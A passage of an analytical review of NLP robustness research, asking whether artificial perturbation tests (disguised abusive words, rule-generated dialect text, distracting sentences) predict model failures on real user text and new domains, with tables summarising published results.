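They also tried to help twelve language models by adding two example questions to the prompt, each with its original and edited passages. Across the two selected sets, this reduced the relative loss in 12 of 24 cases with real edits and in 12 of 24 with artificial ones. In one apparent success, real edits in the prompt cut OLMo 7B's loss on the SQuAD 1.1 questions from 8.05% to 0.56%. But the model did better without the examples, scoring 90.17 rather than 76.50 on the original passages and 82.91 rather than 76.07 on the edited ones.

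### Disguised words in online comments

Unlike Wikipedia's editors, some people who post abuse respell words to get past automatic filters. Testers imitate this with programs that alter the letters of offensive words. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) checked how many of these programs' altered words had ever appeared in real comments.

They checked this in two ways. On Reddit, they took five common offensive words and counted an altered form as real if at least 50 different people had used it. For news sites, they took more than 3,000 offensive words and looked for the altered forms in 34 million comments. TextBugger, a tool known for imitating human typos, produced 244 forms for the Reddit check, and 126 of them (51.6%) were real. In the news comments, only about 11,000 of its 152,000 forms (7.1%) appeared. The rates differ partly because people have invented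 many spellings for a handful of very common insults and far fewer for the thousands of rarer ones.

Le and colleagues also built ANTHRO, a tool that collects altered words from people's writing instead of inventing them. It searched 18 million texts, many of them abusive, for words that sound like a given word but are spelled differently, and found more than 600,000. About 56% of its forms for the long word list also appeared in the 34 million news comments, a separate collection. Over 40% were missing even though people had written them elsewhere, so a form's absence from the comments doesn't prove that nobody would write it. These rates also count each form once, however often people use it, so a tool could produce mostly unreal forms and still include the few that account for most real use.

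The next table shows how realistic each tool's edits were and how much they harmed RoBERTa, which Le and colleagues had trained to recognise toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. For each comment that RoBERTa had correctly classified as abusive, the tool tried altered words until the classification changed or the tool ran out of options. The percentages are averages over the three tasks. "After cleaning" means a program first removed accents, converted look-alike characters to ordinary letters and corrected the spelling.

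| Tool | Forms found in news comments | Comments that slipped through | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 0.13% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% | 44% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 79% | 64% |
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 85% | 84% |

VIPER fooled RoBERTa every time, but almost none of its edits were ones that people make. A team that relied on that result would have worked on a weakness that simple text cleaning mostly removes. The same cleaning did not help RoBERTa against ANTHRO, which uses altered words that people had written. The pattern is less clear for BERT, which ignores capital letters and accents. After cleaning, TextBugger's artificial edits fooled BERT on 69% of comments and ANTHRO's fooled it on 63%.

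All of these percentages describe an attacker who can keep trying until something works. Most commenters can't test dozens of versions of a sentence, so the results for words altered at random are closer to ordinary use. Le and colleagues ran this test on the Perspective API, which publishers and platforms including the *New York Times* and Reddit have used to score comments for toxicity. Its precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when human-written forms replaced a quarter of the words, and to 0.82 when they replaced half. With altered words from ANTHRO and TextBugger together, chosen to defeat the classifier, it fell to 0.12. BERT, RoBERTa and the version of Perspective in these tests are much weaker than the models that could moderate comments today, so the sizes of these losses are out of date.

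In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) made a test set from human-written alterations and had people check the results. They report that these alterations have different characteristics from those in earlier, program-made sets, which is consistent with the difference Le and colleagues found between invented and collected forms.

Le and colleagues retrained BERT on human-written alterations from the news comments that were not in ANTHRO's own collection, and the average share of comments that ANTHRO could get past it fell from 75% to 35%. When the attacker could also use TextBugger's forms, the gain was smaller, from 82% to 72% on toxic comments and from 88% to 67% on cyberbullying. A classifier that uses only the sound of words let through 10% of ANTHRO's comments. With TextBugger's forms added, it let through 86% and 92% on the same two tasks, more than the ordinary BERT. Defending against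 alterations that people write can therefore leave a system open to those that programs make, and the reverse can happen with typos in translation.

Which words are altered matters here, as it did on Wikipedia. Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) point out in *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems* that earlier tests had altered either every word, which probably overstates the danger, or single words without targeting any, which probably understates it. Aggarwal and Zesch instead asked people which words they would disguise in a post, and altered those. The detectors were almost as vulnerable to these edits as to a white-box attack, in which the attacker can look inside the model to find the most damaging words, and much more vulnerable than to untargeted noise. People who want to evade a filter evidently have a good idea of which words it relies on, so for these users a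 worst-case test is closer to the real risk than random noise is.

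## Do dialect tests made by rule predict failures for real dialect speakers?

Linguists have already described the grammar of many dialects in reference works, but not typos or disguised insults. Testers have turned these descriptions into programs that rewrite standard English in dialect, because few benchmarks exist in any dialect and paying speakers to translate one costs far more than running a program.

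### From grammar to program

In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for eleven features of African American English. A program labels each word with its part of speech and grammatical role, and a rule applies only where the labels fit. The example sentence below is invented, but each step follows one of their rules.

| Rule | The sentence |
|---|---|
| None | There is a man who doesn't have a ticket. |
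| "There is" becomes "it's" | It's a man who doesn't have a ticket. |
| Drop "who" | It's a man doesn't have a ticket. |
| Use one verb form for every person | It's a man don't have a ticket. |
| Mark the negative twice | It's a man don't have no ticket. |

VALUE also swaps words, using a dictionary of 1,988 pairs that Ziems and colleagues derived from tweets. For example, it may change "arguing" to "beefing" or "with" to "wit".

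*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to 189 grammatical features and 50 varieties of English but did not change vocabulary. The features come from eWAVE, a database in which linguists record how common each feature is in each variety. The program applies obligatory features wherever it can, moderately common ones 60% of the time and rare ones 30% of the time. A sentence where three moderately common features could apply therefore gets all three about 22% of the time and none about 6% of the time.

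Speakers mostly accepted the individual edits. For VALUE, three speakers judged each of 2,556 sentence pairs. Depending on the rule, a majority accepted 91% to 98% of the edits checked, and all three agreed on 58% to 85%. For Multi-VALUE, 72 speakers checked 92 of the rules, and each rule was accurate more than 81% of the time. Speakers accepted whole questions less often, since one bad edit makes the whole question wrong. They accepted 82.7% of the changed questions in Chicano English and 66.1% in Indian English.

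These judgments show only that a sentence is possible in the dialect, and speakers might never type it to a machine. The speakers who worked on VALUE disagreed more about what people could comfortably say in a given setting than about grammar.

### How much models lose

On rule-made text, the drop in a model's score varies greatly by dialect. BERT scored 77.2 on a set of conversational questions about passages in standard English. On Ziems and colleagues' rule-made versions, its score fell by 0.6 points in Chicano English, 2.8 in Appalachian English, 6.0 in urban African American English, 6.4 in Indian English and 15.7 in Singapore English.

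Much of this variation reflects how many edits the program makes. The program changed 21.6% of the questions for Chicano English and 85.4% for Indian English. *Trans-EnV* (2025), which also rewrites standard text into other varieties, found that model performance drops more on varieties whose grammar is farther from standard American English, as expected if each edit does a little harm.

A dialect's estimated performance loss depends partly on how many of its features linguists have recorded. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, count 76 features in eWAVE that occur at least rarely in Appalachian English, against 32 in Chicano English. When they ran Multi-VALUE on questions for a chatbot, many of the Chicano versions came out identical to the standard ones. Some Appalachian versions had so many edits that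 the edits harmed the meaning, and they had to regenerate those versions.

### When speakers correct the program

Both projects also built a second test set with dialect speakers' help and tested the same models on it and on the rule-made text. For VALUE, speakers either confirmed the program's version or wrote their own translation. For Multi-VALUE, they rephrased or removed the edits they found ungrammatical. The table shows scores for models trained only on standard English.

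| Dialect and task | Model | Standard English | Rule-made | Speaker-approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English, film reviews | RoBERTa | 94.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| African American English, matching answers to questions | RoBERTa | 92.8 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| African American English, logical relations between sentences | RoBERTa | 83.6 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| Indian English, questions about passages | BERT | 77.2 | 70.8 | 72.3 |
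| Indian English, questions about passages | RoBERTa | 81.8 | 76.1 | 77.7 |
| Chicano English, questions about passages | BERT | 77.2 | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| Chicano English, questions about passages | RoBERTa | 81.8 | 81.5 | 81.6 |

Every model that lost points on the rule-made text also lost points on the approved text, as the existence claim predicts. The losses were also close in size. In Indian English, the loss was about a third larger on the rule-made text than on the approved text, and in African American English it was slightly smaller. On a small sixth task, which the table omits, RoBERTa gained more than a point on both versions.

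This is the best evidence that the size of the gap carries over to real speakers, but it is weaker because speakers didn't write most of the approved text. In VALUE, about 70% of it was program output that speakers accepted. In Multi-VALUE, speakers saw only the questions the program had changed and started from its wording. The comparison therefore shows what happens when people remove the program's mistakes, but it doesn't test features of the dialect that the program never tries to reproduce.

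The same limit applies to repair. After training on rule-made Indian English, BERT's score on the approved questions rose from 72.3 to 75.1 and RoBERTa's from 77.7 to 80.5, recovering 57% and 68% of the losses. That is better than most of the typo repairs in translation achieved, but here the training and test questions came from the same set of rules.

### When speakers rewrite the questions

In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rephrase 1,216 problems in coding, mathematics, logic and planning for a benchmark called ReDial. The speakers had to keep every number, name and condition but could add fillers and change the phrasing to make the problems sound natural. A second speaker checked each version, and people who don't speak the dialect checked that no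 essential information was missing.

| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| o1, an early reasoning model | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 45.6% | 41.0% |

Averaged over all the models that Lin and colleagues tested without special instructions, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 52.9%. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's large loss came from the 240 planning problems, where its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Asking it to reason step by step removed most of that loss. All these models date from 2024 or earlier. o1's small loss, though statistically significant, suggests that current reasoning models would lose less than GPT-4o did.

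Lin and colleagues then applied Multi-VALUE's rules to the same standard problems and tested five of the models on the results, which is the closest thing to a direct test of the question. Accuracy generally fell further as the program inserted more features, but even at the highest setting the losses were generally far smaller than those from the human rewrites. (The paper shows this comparison in a graph, without exact figures.) The only exception was Phi-3-Mini, which lost more accuracy on the rule-made versions than on the human rewrites. It had also lost the least of the five on the human rewrites, so a buyer who compared models on the rule-made versions could easily have misjudged it.

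These findings contradict *Multi-VALUE*, which describes rule-made results as "a lower bound on performance" for a dialect. In Multi-VALUE, speakers started with text already full of edits and mostly removed edits, which brought it closer to standard English. In ReDial, speakers started with standard English and added whatever they thought natural, including much that no rule covers. The rules can therefore overstate or understate the loss in performance, depending on which kind of human text they are compared with.

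ReDial also shows that a typo test is a poor substitute for a dialect test. Lin and colleagues added letter and word errors to the standard problems until the text's perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a model to predict, matched that of the dialect versions. Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3-Medium still did worse on the dialect versions.

The human rewrites also have weaknesses. People asked to put an exam-style problem into dialect may use more dialect than when typing their own questions. Some rewrites may be harder for anyone to follow, since Lin and colleagues list unclear references to quantities among the causes of errors in mathematics. Also, only one person rewrote each problem.

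### When a model does the rewriting

*AAVENUE* (Gupta, Yurtseven and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o-mini to translate five benchmarks into African American English, giving it a few example sentences that speakers had approved. Ten speakers rated how well the translations reflected the dialect, and the average for each task was between 7.0 and 7.3 out of 10. When five language models compared these translations with VALUE's, they usually chose AAVENUE's.

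On four of the tasks, the five models lost at most 3.6 points on the translated versions. On the fifth, which asks questions about several sentences at once, every model lost between 12.5 and 16.2 points. Because the loss on that task was so large and uniform, the translator may have dropped details that the questions depend on. Gupta and colleagues didn't test accuracy on text that people had written, so their results can't show whether model-made dialect predicts failures better than rule-made dialect does. *EnDive* (2025), which covers several dialects, likewise compares its translations with Multi-VALUE's on the quality and variety of the wording. Harvey and colleagues advise against using language models to translate text into dialect, because earlier studies found that the models exaggerate dialect features and imitate how outsiders portray a group.

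### Seventeen models on two kinds of text

Testing the ranking claim requires many models and both kinds of text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds of text to study 17 reward models, though these are an unusual kind of system. Reward models score possible answers so that developers can train a chatbot to prefer the better ones. A reward model that marks down African American English could teach a chatbot to avoid it.

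Mire and colleagues made the rule-based text by applying ten of VALUE's rules and then a second program that respells words to match their pronunciation. The human text consisted of 2,365 passages, mostly tweets, each of which a person had translated into standard English. The researchers compared each model's scores for the standard and dialect versions of the same answers using paired Cohen's d, where a positive value means the model scored the standard versions higher on average.

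All 17 models preferred standard English on the rule-made text, with values from 0.44 to 1.03. On the human text, only six models significantly preferred the standard version, while nine preferred the dialect version and two showed no clear preference.

| Reward model | Rule-made text | Human text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.47 | −0.65 |

These two models are almost level on the rule-made test but at opposite ends of the list on the human text. Across all 17 models, the Spearman correlation between the two measures is 0.21, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. The rule-made test therefore provides little evidence about which of these models would mark down text that people wrote.

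The human text is also an imperfect reference. Tweets are unlike the answers that reward models usually score, and Mire and colleagues had to present them without a question, a mismatch they think explains part of the difference. Most of the tweets come from a collection that Harvey and colleagues criticise. Its translators were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and they often dropped swear words without being asked. A model's preference for one version over the other may therefore reflect tone or formality instead of dialect.

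### What the rules leave out

Vocabulary and turns of phrase are the most obvious omissions. In ReDial, the most distinctive items in the dialect versions included "gotta", "gon" and "up", which often appeared in phrases such as "wrap it up" where the standard text had "encode the answer". GPT-4o's losses were weakly related to the frequency of such items (correlation of −0.318) and even more weakly to the frequency of twelve features that rules insert (−0.256). In Ziems and colleagues' analysis of VALUE, word swaps turned 5.9% of RoBERTa's correct answers into wrong ones on the task about logical relations, compared with 4.2% for dropping "is" and similar verbs. Multi-VALUE makes no word swaps of this kind.

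Dialect rules may not spell words the way speakers do, because eWAVE draws on interviews and the linguistic literature does not always follow the community's writing conventions. For example, VALUE's rules changed "there are" to "dey", following a standard reference work, but some of the speakers who checked the rules objected and suggested "dey're".

Topic and tone also affect which rules can apply. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) describes a program that inserts markers of Korean regional dialects, collected from spoken conversations. In written-style prose, the rules could apply at only 22% to 62% of the rate in real dialect. Asking for conversational sentences instead raised the rate from 39.0% to 79.6% in a small trial. Even when every rule applied wherever it could, the output had a lower density of markers than real dialect because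 the program's list of markers was too short. VALUE has the opposite problem, since Ziems and colleagues inserted features at a much higher density than most speakers use. *DialectLLM* (2026) criticizes rule-based tools for both missing context and often exaggerating features.

Speakers can also choose how much dialect to use. Mire and colleagues cite interviews in which some African American users described switching to mainstream English in advance because they expected a system to misunderstand them. A program that applies dialect features at fixed rates can't imitate this. Switching also makes test results harder to compare with real use, because users who switch will produce few recorded failures even though the system serves them badly.

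Some of the difficulties dialect speakers face don't come from grammar. *SD-QA* (2021) uses spoken questions in five languages and 24 dialects. A speech recogniser transcribes each question before another program answers it. The speaker's dialect significantly affected how useful the answers were, partly because the recogniser misheard words. Rules that change written grammar don't produce these errors.

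The artificial dialects in Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024), *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, do change vocabulary and spelling, but they often overestimate how much a model loses on real dialects. A program takes a widely spoken language such as Hindi and alters sounds, word endings and whole words at rates the tester sets. Bafna and colleagues estimated the same rates for 19 real dialects and related languages by comparing word lists, then checked how well BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7 billion parameters, translated each into English. Losses generally grew with distance from the widely spoken language in both the real and artificial cases, which is good evidence that distance matters. But the real losses were often smaller than the artificial ones, because an invented word is new to the model, whereas a real dialect word may have appeared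 in its training text or resemble a word in another language it knows. Galician even scored higher than Spanish, the widely spoken language it was compared with, and Bafna and colleagues suspect that the test sentences had leaked into the training data.

Much larger collections of real dialect text now exist, but most have no rule-made counterpart. *DIALECTBENCH* (Faisal, Ahia and colleagues, 2024) covers ten tasks across 281 language varieties and reports substantial performance gaps between standard and non-standard varieties. *INDIC DIALECT* (2026) pairs dialect sentences with standard Hindi and Odia. A researcher could apply rules to the standard sentences in such pairs and compare the drop in performance with the drop on the real dialect sentences. The rules would have to be written first, because languages other than English have no catalogue as thorough as eWAVE. None of the studies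 here compares a rule-made test with messages that dialect speakers sent to a working system for their own purposes.

### A failure in Amazon's shopping assistant

Harvey and colleagues' audit of Rufus, the chatbot in Amazon's shopping app, comes closest to testing a working system. They took questions that Amazon had suggested to customers or reported receiving from them, and used Multi-VALUE to rewrite them in five dialects. They also removed capitals and punctuation in stages and then added typos, which gave 720 prompts. They entered every prompt in the app by hand.

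Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singapore English than to the standard versions. Errors were especially common when the rules removed the verb "is" from a question about a product. Rufus got 6 of 108 questions wrong (6%) when the verb was present, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", and 25 of 36 wrong (69%) when it was removed, as in "This jacket machine washable?" In those cases Rufus searched for other products instead of answering the question. The exact rate is uncertain because each question appears in up to four versions, so the 36 prompts represent far fewer distinct questions, but the difference is much too large to be an accident of wording.

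A rule-made test could have revealed this failure before release. The tool was public, the questions were Amazon's own, and the missing verb is a well-documented feature of African American and Singapore English. An average score over all prompts would have hidden most of the problem, but sorting the errors by rule exposes it. Rule-made tests have an advantage over human rewrites here because the tester knows exactly what changed. The case also supports a limited form of the same-failures claim, that a rule can identify a construction that breaks a live system.

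The audit does not measure how many customers encounter the failure. Harvey and colleagues describe their result as bias against text in a dialect, since no dialect speakers wrote the prompts, and leave a comparison with real users to future work. The number of affected customers could be low if dialect speakers avoid dropping "is" when typing to a shop. It could also be higher than the number of dialect speakers suggests, because many other people drop "is" when typing a quick question. Amazon could find out from its records by counting the product questions that lack a verb and checking how often Rufus answered them with a search.

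## Do perturbation tests predict failures on a new kind of text?

Misspelling a question or putting it into dialect doesn't change what is being asked or which passage it concerns, whereas domain shift changes a text's subject, genre and tone, and what people want to find out from it. Swapping letters in an encyclopedia article about Chicago adds typos, but it doesn't reproduce the differences between that article and a customer's complaint about a kettle.

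Small edits can therefore predict failures on new text only indirectly. The argument is that a model that changes its answer when an irrelevant detail changes has learned superficial patterns from its training text, and that these patterns will cause errors on other text too. Question answering is the best place to check this, because researchers have tested large collections of models on several kinds of text and on edited text.

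### The same kind of question about four kinds of text

For *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues repeated the process that produced SQuAD. They took new passages from Wikipedia, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and matched their lengths to SQuAD's. Paid workers then wrote questions about the passages, using the original instructions and interface. Each of the four sets has between 7,900 and 10,100 questions.

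Because the collection process stayed the same, a lower score on Reddit posts should come from the posts and not from a different style of question. The new Wikipedia set is a check on this, and models scored an average of only 1.5 F1 points lower on it than on the original test.

Miller and colleagues tested more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard, all from 2020 or earlier. The models lost an average of 3.8 points on the *New York Times*, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. After practising on 500 other questions, the researchers answered about 1,000 from each set themselves and lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

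| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon | Loss on Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF with ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

Human scores fell almost as much on the new Wikipedia passages (2.7 points) as on the Amazon reviews, so the switch to reviews seems to have made the task hardly any harder for people.

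It is much less clear why the models scored lower on the new sets. Miller and colleagues checked whether those sets contained more questions of the difficult types. They scored each model separately on each type of answer in SQuAD, such as names or numbers, and reweighted those scores to match the mix in the new set. For Reddit, this predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the measured loss was 14.0. Reweighting by sentence structure predicted a loss of 1.9 points, and reweighting by the kind of reasoning required predicted almost none. Removing faulty questions by hand changed the Amazon scores by less than 0.1 points on average. This makes perturbation tests hard to design, because a tester can't imitate a change without knowing which part of it lowers the scores.

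### What is left for a perturbation test to add

The models' scores on SQuAD accounted for 97% of the variation in their scores on the *New York Times*, 90% on Reddit and 89% on Amazon. A developer who knew only the SQuAD scores could have ranked the models on Amazon reviews fairly accurately, so a perturbation test is useful here only if it explains some of the remaining variation.

That tenth can still matter to someone choosing between good models. XLNet and XLNet-123 differ by 0.2 points on SQuAD and by 4.0 points on Amazon, where their order is reversed. XLNet also lost nearly 10 points on the *New York Times*, where BERT lost about 2, and Miller and colleagues could not remove XLNet's drop by cleaning up unusual punctuation characters. A test that identified XLNet as fragile beforehand would have been useful.

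In an appendix, Miller and colleagues report testing the same models on SQuAD passages with a distracting sentence added. A program writes up to five sentences that resemble the correct answer without contradicting it, and workers discard any ungrammatical or contradictory ones. One version of the test adds one of the remaining sentences at random. The other tries all of them on each model and counts the worst result.

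| Test set | Variation between models that SQuAD scores explain | Points gained per extra point on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 99% | 0.92 |
| *New York Times* | 97% | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 90% | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 89% | 1.36 |
| Distracting sentence, chosen at random | 79% | 1.48 |
| Distracting sentence, worst of five | 73% | 1.51 |

Clean scores predict resistance to distracting sentences less well than they predict performance on Reddit or Amazon. The distraction test therefore measures something the clean score misses, as any useful perturbation test must. But the extra information helps only if models that resist distraction better than their clean scores predict also do better than expected on new text. The appendix includes no test of this.

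A simple correlation between the two tests would not settle it either, because general skill raises both scores. If the extra information in the distraction test had nothing to do with Amazon reviews, the expected correlation would still be the product of each test's correlation with the clean scores:

$$r = \sqrt{0.73} \times \sqrt{0.89} \approx 0.85 \times 0.94 \approx 0.8.$$

A correlation of 0.8 between scores on distracting sentences and scores on Amazon reviews would not show that the artificial test predicts failures on real text. On these figures, a test that contributed nothing would produce the same correlation, and the plain SQuAD score would correlate more strongly, at 0.94.

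### Hard text and unfamiliar text

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separated the effect of unfamiliar text from the effect of harder text by also training a model on the new kind of text. Let $A_{oo}$ be the accuracy of a model trained and tested on the old text, $A_{on}$ its accuracy on the new text, and $A_{nn}$ the accuracy of a model trained and tested on the new text. Then

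$$\underbrace{A_{oo} - A_{on}}_{\text{observed loss}} = \underbrace{A_{nn} - A_{on}}_{\text{unfamiliarity}} + \underbrace{A_{oo} - A_{nn}}_{\text{difficulty}}.$$

In their example, a model scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on another kind, a loss of 15 points. If a model trained on the second kind would score 80 on it, then 10 of the 15 points are lost because that text is harder, and 5 because the first model wasn't trained on it.

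Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 shifts between domains, using seven tasks and 21 models, from small encoder-only models to GPT-4. In five of the seven tasks, difficulty accounted for 75% to 96% of the variation in the trained models' observed performance losses. They conclude that test sets built to be hard, including artificially edited ones, make domain shift look worse than it usually is.

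Average losses varied greatly with the task. RoBERTa lost 3.0 points on judging whether a review is positive and 23.9 on finding what a review says about particular features of a product. It lost only 0.3 points on questions about Wikipedia passages when the subject changed, for example from history to science. The models that Miller and colleagues tested lost 14 to 17 points on Reddit and Amazon text. The two studies used different models and versions of SQuAD, but the contrast suggests that models lose few points on a new topic within the same genre and can lose many on a new genre.

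Calderon and colleagues found almost no connection between a given model's scores on the old and new text. Across pairs of domains, the rank correlation for trained models ran from −0.28 to 0.31, depending on the task. This doesn't contradict the finding from Miller and colleagues. Clean scores show which of many models will do best on Amazon reviews, but not whether a given model will do worse on Amazon reviews or news articles.

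An edited version of the old test set has the same weakness. It gives each model one result, wherever the operator plans to use the model, so it can't distinguish a move to product reviews from a move to tenants' letters. The score of a model trained on the new text was a far better guide, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 in five of the tasks, but getting that score requires labelled examples from the new domain.

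### Which models and training methods beat the trend

Awadalla and colleagues tested for effective robustness using SQuAD as the clean test and 15 other datasets, including exam questions, film plots and medical articles, as the new text. Encoder-only models and models that generate text did equally well when trained on SQuAD in the same way. Larger versions of BERT and GPT-2 scored higher on the new text, but only by as much as their SQuAD scores predicted. Training only a small part of a model's weights made no difference.

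The best prompted model matched the best SQuAD-trained model on the other sets, despite scoring more than 10 points lower on SQuAD itself. Models trained on a small number of examples to write out answers also beat the trend, but their advantage shrank as the number of examples grew from 16 to 1,024. This suggests that heavy training on one kind of text makes a model's ability more specific to that kind.

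Training on more varied data helped some models. Miller and colleagues tested systems from a contest in which entrants trained on SQuAD and five other datasets. The best, Delphi, did clearly better on Reddit and Amazon text than its SQuAD score predicted, but many others gained little or nothing.

The two robustness methods that did not help Awadalla and colleagues both borrow from adversarial training, which is a first sign that practice with small alterations does not carry over to new text. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *Generalized but not Robust?* by running the same models on edited questions and on new datasets. They trained BERT in five ways to answer questions that people had typed into Google. They edited questions with six automatic methods, such as swapping letters and substituting synonyms. The new datasets include school textbooks, medical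 articles and film plots. Scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly, and losses are relative to scores on the familiar questions.

| Training | Familiar questions | Edited questions | New datasets | Loss to edits | Loss on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.76 | 59.54 | 32.91 | 4.22 | 30.85 |
| Five extra datasets | 65.07 | 60.98 | 42.69 | 4.09 | 22.38 |
| Randomly edited copies added | 63.84 | 60.50 | 32.35 | 3.34 | 31.49 |
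| Method that discourages shortcuts | 64.58 | 60.58 | 34.34 | 4.00 | 30.24 |
| Only the hardest tenth of the data | 49.56 | 47.38 | 21.38 | 2.18 | 28.18 |

The five models ranked in the same order on the edited questions as on the familiar ones, so the edits added nothing to the ranking. The drops in score from the edits were misleading, because among the four models with a reasonable clean score, the one trained on edited copies lost the least on the edited questions and the most on the new datasets.

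The comparison also matters for fixing a system. Training on five extra datasets raised the score on new text by 9.8 points but the score on edited questions by only 1.4. A developer who judged the extra data by the edited questions would have thought it barely helped. Training on randomly edited copies raised the score on edited questions by a point and lowered the score on new text by half a point. The largest gain from these copies, 2.4 points, was on the kind of edit used in training. Differences of about a point could be chance, but the 9.8-point gain is too large to dismiss.

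Gokhale and colleagues also tested models on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Training on only a tenth of the data gave the best average on a group of diagnostic tests (65.8, against 61.7 for standard training) but by far the worst score on edited sentences (64.3, against 79.7). The diagnostic tests are closer to hand-built puzzles than to new kinds of ordinary writing, so this result is weaker evidence about domain shift than the one for question answering.

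### Editing the new text instead of the old

Perturbation tests predict failures on a new kind of text better when the tester perturbs examples of that text. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, made ten altered copies of each example from the new domain and counted how many received the model's most common answer. If a model rates seven copies of a review as four stars and three as five stars, its consistency on that review is 0.7. An operator can calculate the average over all the reviews without knowing the correct ratings.

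One study trained hundreds of RoBERTa models on Amazon reviews from one product category and tested each on the others. The consistency of a model's predictions under perturbation accounted for 97% of the variation in accuracy on the new categories, and accuracy estimates based on it were off by 1.3 points on average. For natural language inference across genres, consistency accounted for 93% of the variation. The shares were lower, 66% and 58%, for an older type of network with no general language training.

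Results on medical text depended on the kind of edit. Consistency under three fairly careful methods, such as translating a sentence into another language and back, accounted for 69% to 74% of the variation in RoBERTa models' performance on clinical notes. Consistency under random word replacement accounted for only 3%, although that method had worked as well as the others on product reviews. A crude edit may therefore look adequate on ordinary text but fail on specialised text, where operators most need the prediction.

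There are good reasons to discount the highest figures. Ng and colleagues turned consistency into an accuracy estimate by fitting a line to other models' true accuracy on the new domain, which requires labels that an operator could use to measure the model directly. They also deliberately gave many models wrong training labels to produce a wide range of quality, which raises correlations. They did not adjust for clean accuracy either. Consistency ranked about 92% of pairs of RoBERTa models correctly on both familiar and unfamiliar reviews, so it may largely measure general skill.

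When the models being compared were of different kinds, the share of pairs that the perturbation method put in the right order fell to 79% on reviews, slightly below the 84% for a method based on the models' own confidence. The perturbation method still comes closer than any other described here to predicting accuracy on a new kind of text, and it uses a sample of that text to do so.

### New text that no longer causes failures

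A model may also fail an artificial test but do well on new text. Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, collected the combinations of training and test data that researchers had used to study robustness between 2020 and 2022. They trained 19 models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on the most common combinations. In 14 combinations where the test data came from a different source, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the new source, so those 14 test sets can no longer expose a weakness in a good model.

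They also ran challenge sets, which contain inputs that people chose or altered to be difficult. The two kinds of test agreed in three of the four tasks below.

| Task | Text from new sources | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | Mostly small losses | Small losses |
| Natural language inference | Mostly small losses | Large losses on several sets |
| Recognising paraphrases | Losses on almost every set | Large losses |
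| Answering questions about passages | Losses throughout | Large losses on many sets |

Inference is the exception, because a developer who relied on the challenge sets would have expected failures on new genres that mostly did not occur. The best model got only 50% to 66% right on ANLI, a deliberately difficult collection, but good models lost little accuracy when tested on a different ordinary source. Calderon and colleagues also found that RoBERTa lost just 1.5 points on average when the genre of the inference text changed.

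For questions about passages, the artificial tests correctly predicted that models would score lower on new kinds of text but underestimated the drop. The best models lost about 9 or 10 points to distracting sentences and 1.4 to ordinary paraphrases, but 25 on questions about CNN articles and 26 on questions from Google searches. Miller and colleagues note that people also score 10 points lower on the CNN questions than on SQuAD, so the models' weaknesses don't explain all of the larger loss.

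CheckLists, which test one basic skill at a time, exposed more failures. Some of their items are perturbation tests, such as checking whether a typo changes the answer, and others test skills such as handling negation. Models that recognised duplicate questions with more than 89% accuracy on the usual test scored as low as 51% on the CheckList, and on seven of its 53 tests no model scored above 60%. Larger models usually did better, but the gains levelled off. Gupta and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which a small edit changes the correct answer, so the model's answer must change too. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, answered far fewer whole sets correctly than its score on the original questions would suggest.

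Gupta and colleagues trust adversarial attacks least, because they found that simple defenses can stop the attacks and that reports had exaggerated the attacks' success. A high failure rate under such an attack is therefore weak evidence about how a system will handle ordinary text, familiar or new.

### Do clean scores still predict results for large language models?

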